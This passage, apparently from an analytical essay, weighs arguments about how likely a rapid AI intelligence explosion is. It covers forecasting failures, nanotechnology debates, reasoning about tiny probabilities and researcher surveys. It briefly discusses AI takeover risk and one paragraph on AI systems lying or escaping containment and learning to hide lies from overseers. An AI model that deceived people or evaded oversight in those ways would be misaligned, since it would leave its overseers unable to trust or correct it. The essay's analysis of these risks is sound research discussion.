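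Another of Nordmann's examples had a mixed outcome. Paralyzed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. The draft minutes of a workshop extrapolated this to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling words by concentrating to communicating thoughts, because scientists did not know how to find a thought in the brain. The forecast failed, so Nordmann was right about the date. But in 2023 two research teams reported implants that produced 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the speed of conversation. These implants avoided the obstacle he identified, because they decoded the signals that the brain sends to the muscles used in speech and did not need to find thoughts.

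Nordmann turned to the singularity in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. Nordmann therefore sees no reason to extend it to brain science or medicine as if it were a law of nature. He also doubts that technological progress has been accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and he thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have mattered less. This is a good reply to people who forecast a singularity by extending a curve, but it does not affect Good's argument, which depends on what machines could do once they could design better machines, whatever the pace of progress before that.

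### Stross's doubts

Some readers assumed that the science fiction writer Charles Stross expected a singularity because he had written a novel about one, *Accelerando*. But in *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross (2011) guessed that a human-equivalent AI was unlikely to rapidly turn itself into something like a god. He conceded that he could not rule this out. To do so, he would have to prove that a very complex activity nobody had really attempted was impossible.

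Stross's main reason was that people would not want to build a humanlike mind. Human intelligence evolved to help primates survive, and it comes with laziness, unstable moods and goals of its own. He wanted a self-driving car that would take him where he was going without arguing. He added that if a program were conscious, switching it off might be murder, so societies might restrict the research. He expected machines to become steadily more helpful, without a fast or slow takeoff. He did not rule out a singularity, but thought it unwise to live as if one were coming in his lifetime.

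The economist Robin Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Stross on Singularity* that the differences between AI and humans are little help in predicting when AI will arrive or how fast it will improve. That seems right, because a machine can do AI research without moods or personal ambitions, and AI companies want machines that do it. Stross's argument gives a reason to expect AI that is unlike a person, which is compatible with an intelligence explosion.

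His conclusion is more careful than his argument because it concerns only how he should live. A government might not be able to ignore the same probability.

### The technologies missing from the lists

Clarke's examples of experts who wrongly ruled things out cannot show how often experts are wrong, because they are subject to selection bias, a distortion that comes from how someone chose the cases. Suppose experts dismissed 1,000 proposed technologies and 20 of these later worked. An author who collects famous mistakes will find the 20, but hardly anyone writes about the 980 that never worked. Readers may conclude that experts who say "never" are usually wrong, when in this example they were wrong 2 percent of the time.

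The lists also leave out technologies that experts thought possible but that never arrived. The United States spent about a billion dollars between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. Engineers flew a working reactor on a plane, but no plane ever flew on nuclear power. Such a bomber was physically possible, but the shielding was heavy, a crash would have been dangerous, and missiles made the bomber less useful.

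Skeptics can make the same mistake by collecting forecasts that failed. They face an extra problem, because a technology that has not arrived yet still could. In 1902, a year before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, a skeptic could have listed centuries of failed flying machines. A fairer test would be to choose predictions with deadlines before their outcomes are known, then count how many come true. No such record exists for AI takeoff.

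### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is a useful case because its supporters and critics argued about it in print for decades before anyone could do the key experiments. Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler proposed machines called assemblers, which would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. According to *Drexler’s Nanotech Forecast*, he predicted that assemblers would exist within 30 years, by 2016.

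In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a 2001 article in Scientific American, Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, asked how soon such robots would arrive and answered, "The simple answer is never." He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and that a machine controlling each one would need more "fingers" than could fit into the space, since the fingers are also made of atoms. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

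The two men then debated this in four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. He argued that the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbors, so a machine only has to position the molecule, as enzymes do in living cells. He also quoted Smalley as saying, much like Clarke's rule, that when scientists say something is impossible, "they're probably wrong".

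Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler chose the machine without water. His factories would use conveyors and mechanical arms to bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected each device to perform millions of operations per second, about as reliably as the switches in a computer. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He thought the list of reactions that worked reliably this way would be "very, very short".

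By the end, Drexler and Smalley both accepted that a mechanical arm could cause reactions, and their disagreement had narrowed to how many of those reactions it could control. Chemists could investigate that in a laboratory, one reaction at a time. Smalley still concluded that an assembler could not work, partly because Drexler had not given him a working strategy. The lack of a strategy was good evidence that assemblers would be difficult to build, but it could not show that nobody would ever find a way to build them.

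A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the question after Congress asked for a related study. Its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), acknowledges that Drexler's arguments used accepted science and compares them to Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets. But the committee found feasibility hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas experimentally. A calculation might show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such factories could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments to connect the theory with practice. Drexler later called the recommendations favorable in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, though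 the committee had mainly supported further research rather than his conclusions.

An experiment of the kind the committee wanted came 20 years later. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported that they had placed carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) describes the method. A tool molecule carries two carbon atoms in its structure. A microscope that can control distances smaller than an atom brings the tool and a prepared site together. The carbon pair bonds to the silicon, and when the tool pulls away, its link to the pair breaks. Working at −269 °C, the team arranged nine pairs in an X and, in another experiment, formed new bonds between carbon atoms.

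*Mechanosynthesis*, an essay sympathetic to Drexler, argues that these experiments begin to answer whether mechanical positioning can control reactions outside water. They show that sticky fingers are not a universal obstacle, because this tool releases the atoms it places. They do much less to answer Smalley's last objection, because the list of successful reactions is still short. The experiments are also very far from a factory. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms. One tool placing a pair of atoms a million times a second would need roughly 800 million years to assemble a gram, so a practical factory would need a vast number of tools working at once, almost without error.

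Meanwhile, most work on molecular technology went in another direction. *Nanotechnology*, a web page begun in 1995 and revised in July 2026, describes how even people whom Drexler inspired ended up with methods closer to wet chemistry than to tiny rigid machines. Its author read Drexler around 1990 and was convinced, but had stopped believing by 2004. The author still thinks Drexler's idea was worth pursuing and that, without it, real nanotechnology would have come later or not at all.

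Drexler's date was wrong, and Smalley's "never" looks less certain than it did in 2001. The committee's answer has held up best. Someone planning in 1986 for the next 30 years could have ignored assemblers without loss, but could not have justified this by arguing that assemblers were impossible, because no law of physics excluded them.

In *Techno-pipe dreams*, the science writer Philip Ball recalls that 30 years ago nanotechnology was expected to change everything soon, and he warns readers not to fall for Silicon Valley's "magical thinking" again with AI. The comparison is a good reason to distrust confident dates for AI advances. It is a weaker reason to dismiss self-improving AI, because AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, whereas for decades nobody could carry out even the first steps of Drexler's nanotechnology program.

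### Estimating how hard a technology is

If difficulty is the evidence that matters, researchers could study it directly, and Denain and Ho (2026) propose doing so one technology at a time in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*. They begin with a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that AIs far better than humans at research would probably take only a year or two to invent molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research, but they doubt that enough brilliant AI workers could necessarily build such technologies in a couple of years, because hardly anyone has worked out how hard the technologies are.

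Denain and Ho's method extends exploratory engineering. A researcher would work out a plausible engineering route to a particular technology, add explicit assumptions about the AIs doing the work, and vary those assumptions to see how the results change. For example, the AIs might match human experts and work at human speed, or a hundred times faster. Denain and Ho know of only one public study like this. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labor could build, and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

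Suppose a technology needs ten years of design followed by ten years of experiments. AIs that design a hundred times faster would cut the total from 20 years to a little over ten. If they could also finish the experiments a hundred times faster, by running many at once, the total would fall to about ten weeks. To choose between these estimates, a researcher would have to find out which experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

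Denain and Ho consider the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. They reply that researchers can start with something easier to describe, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This is a good reply, but finding that the expert-level AIs could not do it would only make a rapid breakthrough in nanotechnology less likely, not rule it out. Smarter AIs might still succeed, perhaps by a route that the researcher had not considered.

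The method also depends on how well exploratory engineering works. Denain and Ho give examples of its successes but admit that they selected them, and that the record might look much worse if people could see all the failed attempts. And the proposal is mainly about what AIs could build after automating AI research, so a study of nanotechnology could show that a takeoff would need longer to transform the physical world without showing how quickly the AIs themselves would improve.

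## How low a probability an untested argument can justify

Two people can agree that a fast AI takeoff is physically possible and that nobody has proved it won't happen, yet one may put its probability at ten percent and the other at one in a billion. The second person has ruled it out for almost every practical purpose. But no experiment supports the one-in-a-billion estimate, so it rests entirely on an argument, and arguments are sometimes wrong.

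### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That number holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The laws of probability then give:

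P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The physicist has supplied only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe given a sound argument. Suppose the argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening if it is:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total is about one in 10,000, or a hundred thousand times the physicist's number. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so it would hardly change if the physicist refined the calculation to one in a trillion. Even an argument that something is impossible, which makes P(X|A) zero, would leave the total at about one in 10,000.

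A 1 percent chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones get, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also distinguish errors in an argument's calculations, its model and its theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the error, which was in his theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which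 heats the Earth from inside.

### The particle-collider debate

The formula came out of a dispute about whether physicists could accidentally destroy the Earth. In the late 1990s, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to smash heavy nuclei together in a new collider. Some people feared that the collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until nothing else was left. Physicists usually answered this by pointing to cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

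Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noted that a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might do no harm, whereas two beams meeting head-on could leave one moving slowly. They therefore based their safety argument on supernovas. If collisions in space produced dangerous strangelets, newly forming stars would absorb them and explode, and astronomers would see more supernovas than they do. They concluded that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the limit it set on the risk.

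The physicist Adrian Kent had already made a similar complaint in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), calling even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the purpose is to rule out a global catastrophe.

Five years after the collider started, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the cosmic-ray argument for safety in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets have been destroyed. They tried to fill the gap by arguing that if such disasters were common, most civilizations would have arisen earlier than ours. From the date of the Earth's formation, they derived a limit on the risk from colliders of one in a trillion per year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this argument contained a fundamental error. If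 disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting five billion years is the same whenever it formed, so the rate can't be inferred from the formation date. If Kent is right, experts missed a flaw in the safety case for years and then introduced another when they tried to fix it.

By 2008 the worry had shifted to microscopic black holes that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, might produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 of the collider's research programs. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". They published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure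 below 10<sup>-40</sup> in a talk at Oxford.

No argument in physics is reliable enough to support a probability of 10<sup>-40</sup> by itself. But Ord and colleagues acknowledge that Giddings and Mangano built their case well, with three arguments that would all have to fail for a disaster to happen. The first was that the black holes would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If that was wrong too, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

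Ord and colleagues still wanted more analysis before the collider ran. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths (the number of people a disaster would kill multiplied by its probability). With 6.5 billion people alive and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had shown it was that low.

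### The number nobody knows

Nobody had shown that it was above 0.15 percent either. The formula's main limit is that P(X|not A) needs support of its own, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is for the collider. The result depends heavily on this value, as these examples show for an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of X if it is flawed | Total chance of X |
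|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | about 1 in 91 million |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |

One way to estimate the second column is to ask what a sensible person would have believed without the argument. Someone who gave the disaster a 1 percent chance beforehand, and trusts the argument 99 percent, should end up at about one in 10,000. Someone who already thought the disaster extremely unlikely can end up much lower. A lottery player can be confident that a ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning, even though people often make arithmetic mistakes, because a mistake in working out the odds is no reason to expect this ticket to win.

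The LessWrong essay *Advancing Certainty* uses this kind of case to defend very low probabilities. It argues that doubt about a model needs reasons just as the model does, and that "science has been wrong before" is a poor one. People now know why Kelvin was wrong and can avoid repeating his mistake. That is fair, but knowing about his mistake helps only with mistakes of the same kind, and the flaws that matter most in an argument for a one-in-a-billion probability are the ones nobody has found yet.

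An unknown flaw in an argument could mean that the true risk is lower or higher than the argument concludes, but a probability of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. The same reasoning lowers probabilities that are close to 100 percent, so it affects both sides of the dispute about AI. Suppose a skeptic argues that the chance of a fast takeoff is one in a million, but the argument has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the chance of a fast takeoff is 5 percent if it is. The overall chance is then about 1 percent. Now suppose an enthusiast argues that a fast takeoff is 99.9 percent certain, with the same chance of a flaw and the same 5 percent if there is one. The overall chance is then about 81 percent, well short of Good's "unquestionably".

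These inputs are invented, but it is hard to see how anyone could defend inputs small enough to keep the skeptic's total near one in a million. Collider physicists could rely on well-tested theories and billions of years of natural collisions, but nobody has a tested theory of how AI systems improve themselves, and the equivalent has not happened naturally 100,000 times. Arguments can make a fast takeoff look unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, but they cannot currently justify a probability as low as one in a billion.

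### Kruel's five premises

Skeptics can also reach a low probability by breaking the scenario into steps. A scenario is conjunctive if it needs every one of several conditions to hold, and each added condition makes it less likely. Alexander Kruel argued in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* that an intelligence explosion is "strongly conjunctive". He was questioning whether people should donate to the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI. He listed five premises about fast, and therefore dangerous, self-improvement:

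1. It is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default outcome once people create artificial general intelligence.
5. People will develop artificial general intelligence quickly.

Kruel illustrated the gap between the second and third premises with antimatter. Half a gram would explode with the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but he cited an estimate that producing it would take two billion years. He also doubted that more computing power could replace experiments, feedback and a society of researchers with different interests, because nobody can tell in advance which research will lead to discoveries.

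He did not assign probabilities to the premises. If each of the five has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33 percent. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even though each of its premises is probably true. Small changes in the premises' probabilities also change the result considerably. It falls to 17 percent if each premise is 70 percent likely and rises to 59 percent if each is 90 percent likely.

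But Kruel's premises are not independent. Anything economically feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. If the third premise is true, the first two must be true as well, so the first three together have an 80 percent chance of being true rather than 51 percent. The chance that all five are true rises from 33 to 51 percent. In general, five premises at 80 percent each could have a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 80 percent, depending on how they are related.

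An intelligence explosion may not need the last two premises either. People could take a century to develop human-level AI and still see it improve very fast afterwards, so the fifth premise matters more for how well they could prepare. Without that premise, the total is 64 percent. Even if the fourth premise is false, someone could bring about self-improvement deliberately. If there is a 50 percent chance of that in such a case, the chance of getting past this step rises from 80 to 90 percent, and the total rises to 72 percent.

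The same doubts about each premise can produce a probability of 33 or 72 percent, depending on which premises the scenario needs. The 80 percent figures were arbitrary, so this doesn't show that the true probability is 72 percent.

### Many routes to one outcome

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argued in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that an intelligence explosion is disjunctive, meaning that only one of several routes to it has to work. They wrote that people might design an AI from scratch or copy the structure of a human brain into a computer, and that better hardware, algorithms, data or neuroscience could each help. They did not assume that Moore's law would continue or that AI progress would accelerate. They compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which happened many times along different paths, and added that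 people tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that can come about in many ways.

If five independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 percent. An enthusiast can raise this probability by listing more routes, just as a skeptic can lower Kruel's by listing more premises.

Routes can also fail together. Suppose all five depend on a single condition, for example that self-improvement keeps producing gains, and there is a 50 percent chance that this condition holds. If it holds, each route has a 40 percent chance of working, and if it doesn't, none works. Each route still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops from 67 to 46 percent. Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument is therefore more convincing about reaching human-level AI, where the routes differ, than about a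 fast takeoff, where diminishing returns could block every route.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of conjunctive reasoning, in which the probabilities of several required stages are multiplied together, the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74 percent. Trump won the nomination. Silver's mistake was probably in the later stages, where he should have estimated the chances of a candidate who had already surprised everyone several times. Yudkowsky adds that people forget alternative routes to the outcome and avoid probabilities close to 100 percent, so a long enough list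 of stages makes anything look unlikely.

One famous miss does not discredit the method. Yudkowsky had criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate about freezing people for later revival. Kaufman replied that his probabilities accounted for the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He asked for more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. Another participant recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

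In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) multiplied six conditional probabilities and got about a 5 percent chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity, with catastrophic results, by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10 percent. He treated the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. He also rewrote the argument with fewer steps to check whether the number of steps was affecting the result, but warned that merging steps can hide necessary conditions. His scenario does not require an intelligence explosion, so doubting that one will happen does not rule out the danger he describes.

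### When a small chance should affect a decision

If nobody can get the probability of a scenario close to zero, a terrible enough scenario might seem to justify any sacrifice. Philosophers call one version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion lives in return. If you give the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, handing over the wallet saves 1,000 lives on average. If you give it a lower chance, the stranger can promise to save more lives.

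*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that every way of weighing small probabilities against huge gains has a consequence that is hard to accept. In their example, you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, which seems a good trade. He then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and slightly lower the probability. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for an enormously long life that works less than once in 10<sup>21</sup> times, and you almost certainly die that night. A theory is reckless if it ranks the final ticket above the first, and timid if it rules out a trade somewhere along the way, because that means turning down a huge gain to avoid a tiny risk. The remaining option is to accept every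 trade but not the result, which means denying that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

Timidity causes problems in ordinary life too. Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of the paradox, gives the example of someone who runs out of toilet paper because they won't go to the shops in case a car hits them on the way. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can reasonably do without it in such cases, as they did for most of history.

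People who worry about AI mostly reply that they are not relying on tiny probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the claimed chances of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and Carlsmith's 10 percent is an example. They also reply that tiny chances often cancel out. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* notes that Pascal's argument for believing in God works equally well for many rival gods. Similarly, Ord and colleagues consider whether their formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that nobody knows how it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

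The first reply works only for people who have positive evidence for their probabilities. The fact that nobody can rule a technology out does not justify a probability of 10 percent, or any other number, so Nordmann's complaint about reversing the burden of proof still matters. There is positive evidence for AI takeoff, since people can describe how it might happen and AI systems already do part of the work, but that evidence does not support a precise probability.

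Deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile often doesn't require a precise probability. Kent asks in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead, and for most decisions the answer depends on the cost of caution. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, slightly less than the world's annual output. The measure is worth its price if the risk is above one in 10,000. It would be a waste of money at one in a billion, but worthwhile at 1 percent even if that estimate were ten times too high. A measure with the same effect that cost $10 trillion would at best break even, and only if the loss were certain. A scenario that hasn't been ruled out can therefore justify research, monitoring and cheap precautions at a much lower probability than would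 justify stopping a whole industry.

### What can move the estimate early

People can test parts of the argument for a takeoff, even though nobody can test a whole takeoff in advance. An observation is evidence for a takeoff to the extent that it is more likely if one is coming than if one isn't. Suppose someone gives a takeoff a 10 percent chance and watches for a sign that has an 80 percent chance of appearing before a takeoff and a 20 percent chance of appearing anyway. If the sign appears, the estimate should rise to about 31 percent. If it doesn't appear when expected, the estimate should fall to about 3 percent. A sign that is equally likely either way, such as the release of another chatbot that writes pleasant poetry, should not change the estimate.

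The most relevant evidence about self-improvement is whether each round brings larger or smaller gains. To measure this, researchers could let an AI system improve the training of a small model for several rounds, with fixed computing power and no human help. Shrinking gains would support the skeptics, although small models may not behave like large ones. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research at the leading companies are more direct evidence. Forecasters on both sides could also commit to numerical predictions for next year. For disasters, Ord and colleagues similarly recommend checking a theory against the smaller, more frequent events it also predicts.

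They also suggest ways to make the arguments themselves more reliable. Other people can repeat the calculations, and one team can defend a safety case while another attacks it. Separate arguments help even more. If two independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the one-in-10,000 risk from the original example falls to about one in a million. Independent arguments are hard to find for AI, however, because two skeptics who both extrapolate from past progress would be wrong for the same reason.

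Carlsmith expects weaker AI systems to give "warning shots", such as lying to people or breaking out of a contained environment, and regards these as important evidence about their training methods. But a more capable system can better predict which behavior people will notice, and training that punishes lies may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. The warning shots could then stop either because developers had solved the problem or because the systems had become better at hiding it.

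## The case that self-improving AI needs several hard breakthroughs

Someone can accept that AI might one day improve itself very rapidly and still think that getting there will require several major discoveries. On this view, research draws on many different abilities, and refining today's methods will not produce all of them. Each missing ability needs its own breakthrough. Lacking even one would delay or slow a takeoff, because the AI could not do every part of research.

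The claim that self-improving AI needs several hard breakthroughs is stronger than the claim that something is missing. Its supporters have to show that AI lacks at least two necessary abilities, that other strengths cannot make up for them, and that no single discovery would supply them all. For example, an AI with a poor memory might get by without a breakthrough in memory if it could reread its notes a thousand times faster than a person. As with Kruel's five premises, several conditions must all be met, but here the conditions are discoveries. Szilard's idea of a chain reaction is a precedent, since it was no use until other physicists discovered fission.

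### McCarthy's Einsteins and Russell's list

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said in 1978 that success in the field would take the equivalent of 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 times the budget of the Manhattan Project, according to Guillén Torres in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*. The wording varies between retellings, and some leave out the Maxwells and Faradays. The decimals were a joke, but the proportions suggest he thought the field lacked great scientific insights more than money.

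McCarthy had once been more optimistic. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reported that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. McCarthy therefore made his later remark after trying to build one himself, although he gave no argument in it for the number of discoveries. Three-tenths of the Manhattan Project would cost roughly $10 billion in today's money, and the largest AI companies now spend far more than that every year. It is harder to judge how many scientists of Einstein's calibre have worked in the field.

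Stuart Russell named the missing pieces. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he described four areas where he thought AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs:

- **Language and common sense:** a machine should be able to read a textbook and use what it has read.
- **Cumulative learning:** it should build new concepts and theories on top of earlier ones, as scientists do over generations.
- **Discovering actions:** it should invent useful large steps, such as "book a flight", instead of planning every movement of a finger.
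- **Managing mental activity:** it should decide which of many possible lines of thought are worth pursuing.

Russell did not conclude that people could relax, and Thorstad even counts him among the defenders of the singularity hypothesis. Expecting to need several breakthroughs is compatible with that hypothesis because, as Russell argued with the Szilard story, nobody can say how soon a breakthrough will come. Having four gaps instead of one is a reason to expect a longer wait, but it isn't enough to predict a date.

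### What researchers told Kruel

Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers before modern language models existed. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the interviews to 2011–2013, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts. Among those who gave a full set of dates, the median answers were a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2025, 50 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2070. These medians do not represent the whole field, because Kruel wrote to well-known researchers and people others suggested, and not all of them replied.

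Michael Littman, who works on systems that learn by trial and error, expected that an AI would need many advances to make itself massively superhuman. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he described human intelligence as "layer upon layer of interacting subsystems", most of them complex and hard to get right. He thought getting one right would barely improve the whole system, so the last five years before human-level AI would be "pretty boring". He gave even odds of reaching that level by 2062. He put the chance that such an AI would then make itself massively superhuman at essentially zero within hours or days, and at 1 percent within five years.

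Littman had a separate reason for doubting a fast takeoff. He argued that intelligence depends on experimenting with the world, and that a machine cannot replace experiments with self-examination, however clever. He therefore expected human-level AI to improve slowly once it arrived, which he thought would be late because of the number of subsystems. Six years later he still thought that human-level machines would probably come but were very far off, according to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017).

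Other interviewees combined these judgments differently. Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, did not give human-level AI even odds of arriving until 2200. But he said that if it came through breakthroughs in AI design, rather than by copying a brain in detail, "the Singularity will follow". So in his view, the need for hard breakthroughs would delay an intelligence explosion, but making them would lead to one.

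*Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* contains a similar answer from Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research. He gave even odds that by 2050 AI could do about 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people. He put the chance of massive self-improvement from that point at 5 percent within hours, 50 percent within days and 90 percent within five years. In the same interviews, David Plaisted, a computer science professor, found the problems of AI so difficult that he was not worried, and called rapid self-modification "a far out possibility". Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, was the only one of the three to rule the scenario out. He said "It won't happen" and called the question silly, but gave no reason that would exclude it.

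Laurent Orseau, a researcher in general AI, told Kruel that he expected slow progress without a sudden explosion. He reasoned that if the mind's software were easy to improve, natural selection would probably have improved it already. He added that people might need to prepare for a sudden explosion anyway, just in case. Orseau, now at Google DeepMind, has since co-written *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). *From AGI to ASI* concludes that nobody can rule out that AI progress will keep accelerating over the coming years.

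### What 25 researchers saw in the way

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in 2025, by which time researchers could judge the obstacles from working systems. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on self-improvement, eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten through referrals and personal contacts. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

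In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that 21 participants gave a clear answer on whether there was a clear path from current systems to AI that automates AI research. Twelve expected scaling, meaning progress from larger models, more data and more computing power, to continue until AI could match the work of human AI researchers. The other nine must have seen major obstacles, since the study's third category, for unknown obstacles, was empty.

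Most participants at the leading companies saw a clear path. Those at universities were more divided, and several thought the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. He regarded much of it as an enormous search through possible settings for training a model, which AI could do with enough computing power.

Expecting AI to automate research is also different from expecting explosive growth. Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth at some point, and twelve expected scaling to be enough, so at least three must have held both views. They thought AI could do a researcher's job without any breakthrough, but doubted that the gains would build on each other fast enough to cause explosive growth.

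The participants offered several explanations for the split, though none of them shows which side is right. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, where they watch each new model beat expectations. Company researchers also have investors to impress, while academics win respect by finding faults. One participant said that raising these ideas at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

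The study is better evidence of what researchers think is missing than of how many think so. Only 14 percent of the people invited took part, and those who accept an hour's interview on self-improving AI probably find the subject more important than those who decline. Field devised the themes alone, with no one to check them, and used the AI model Claude to sort the transcripts into positions. If two of the twelve who saw a clear path had answered differently, the majority would have been on the other side.

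### The abilities named as missing

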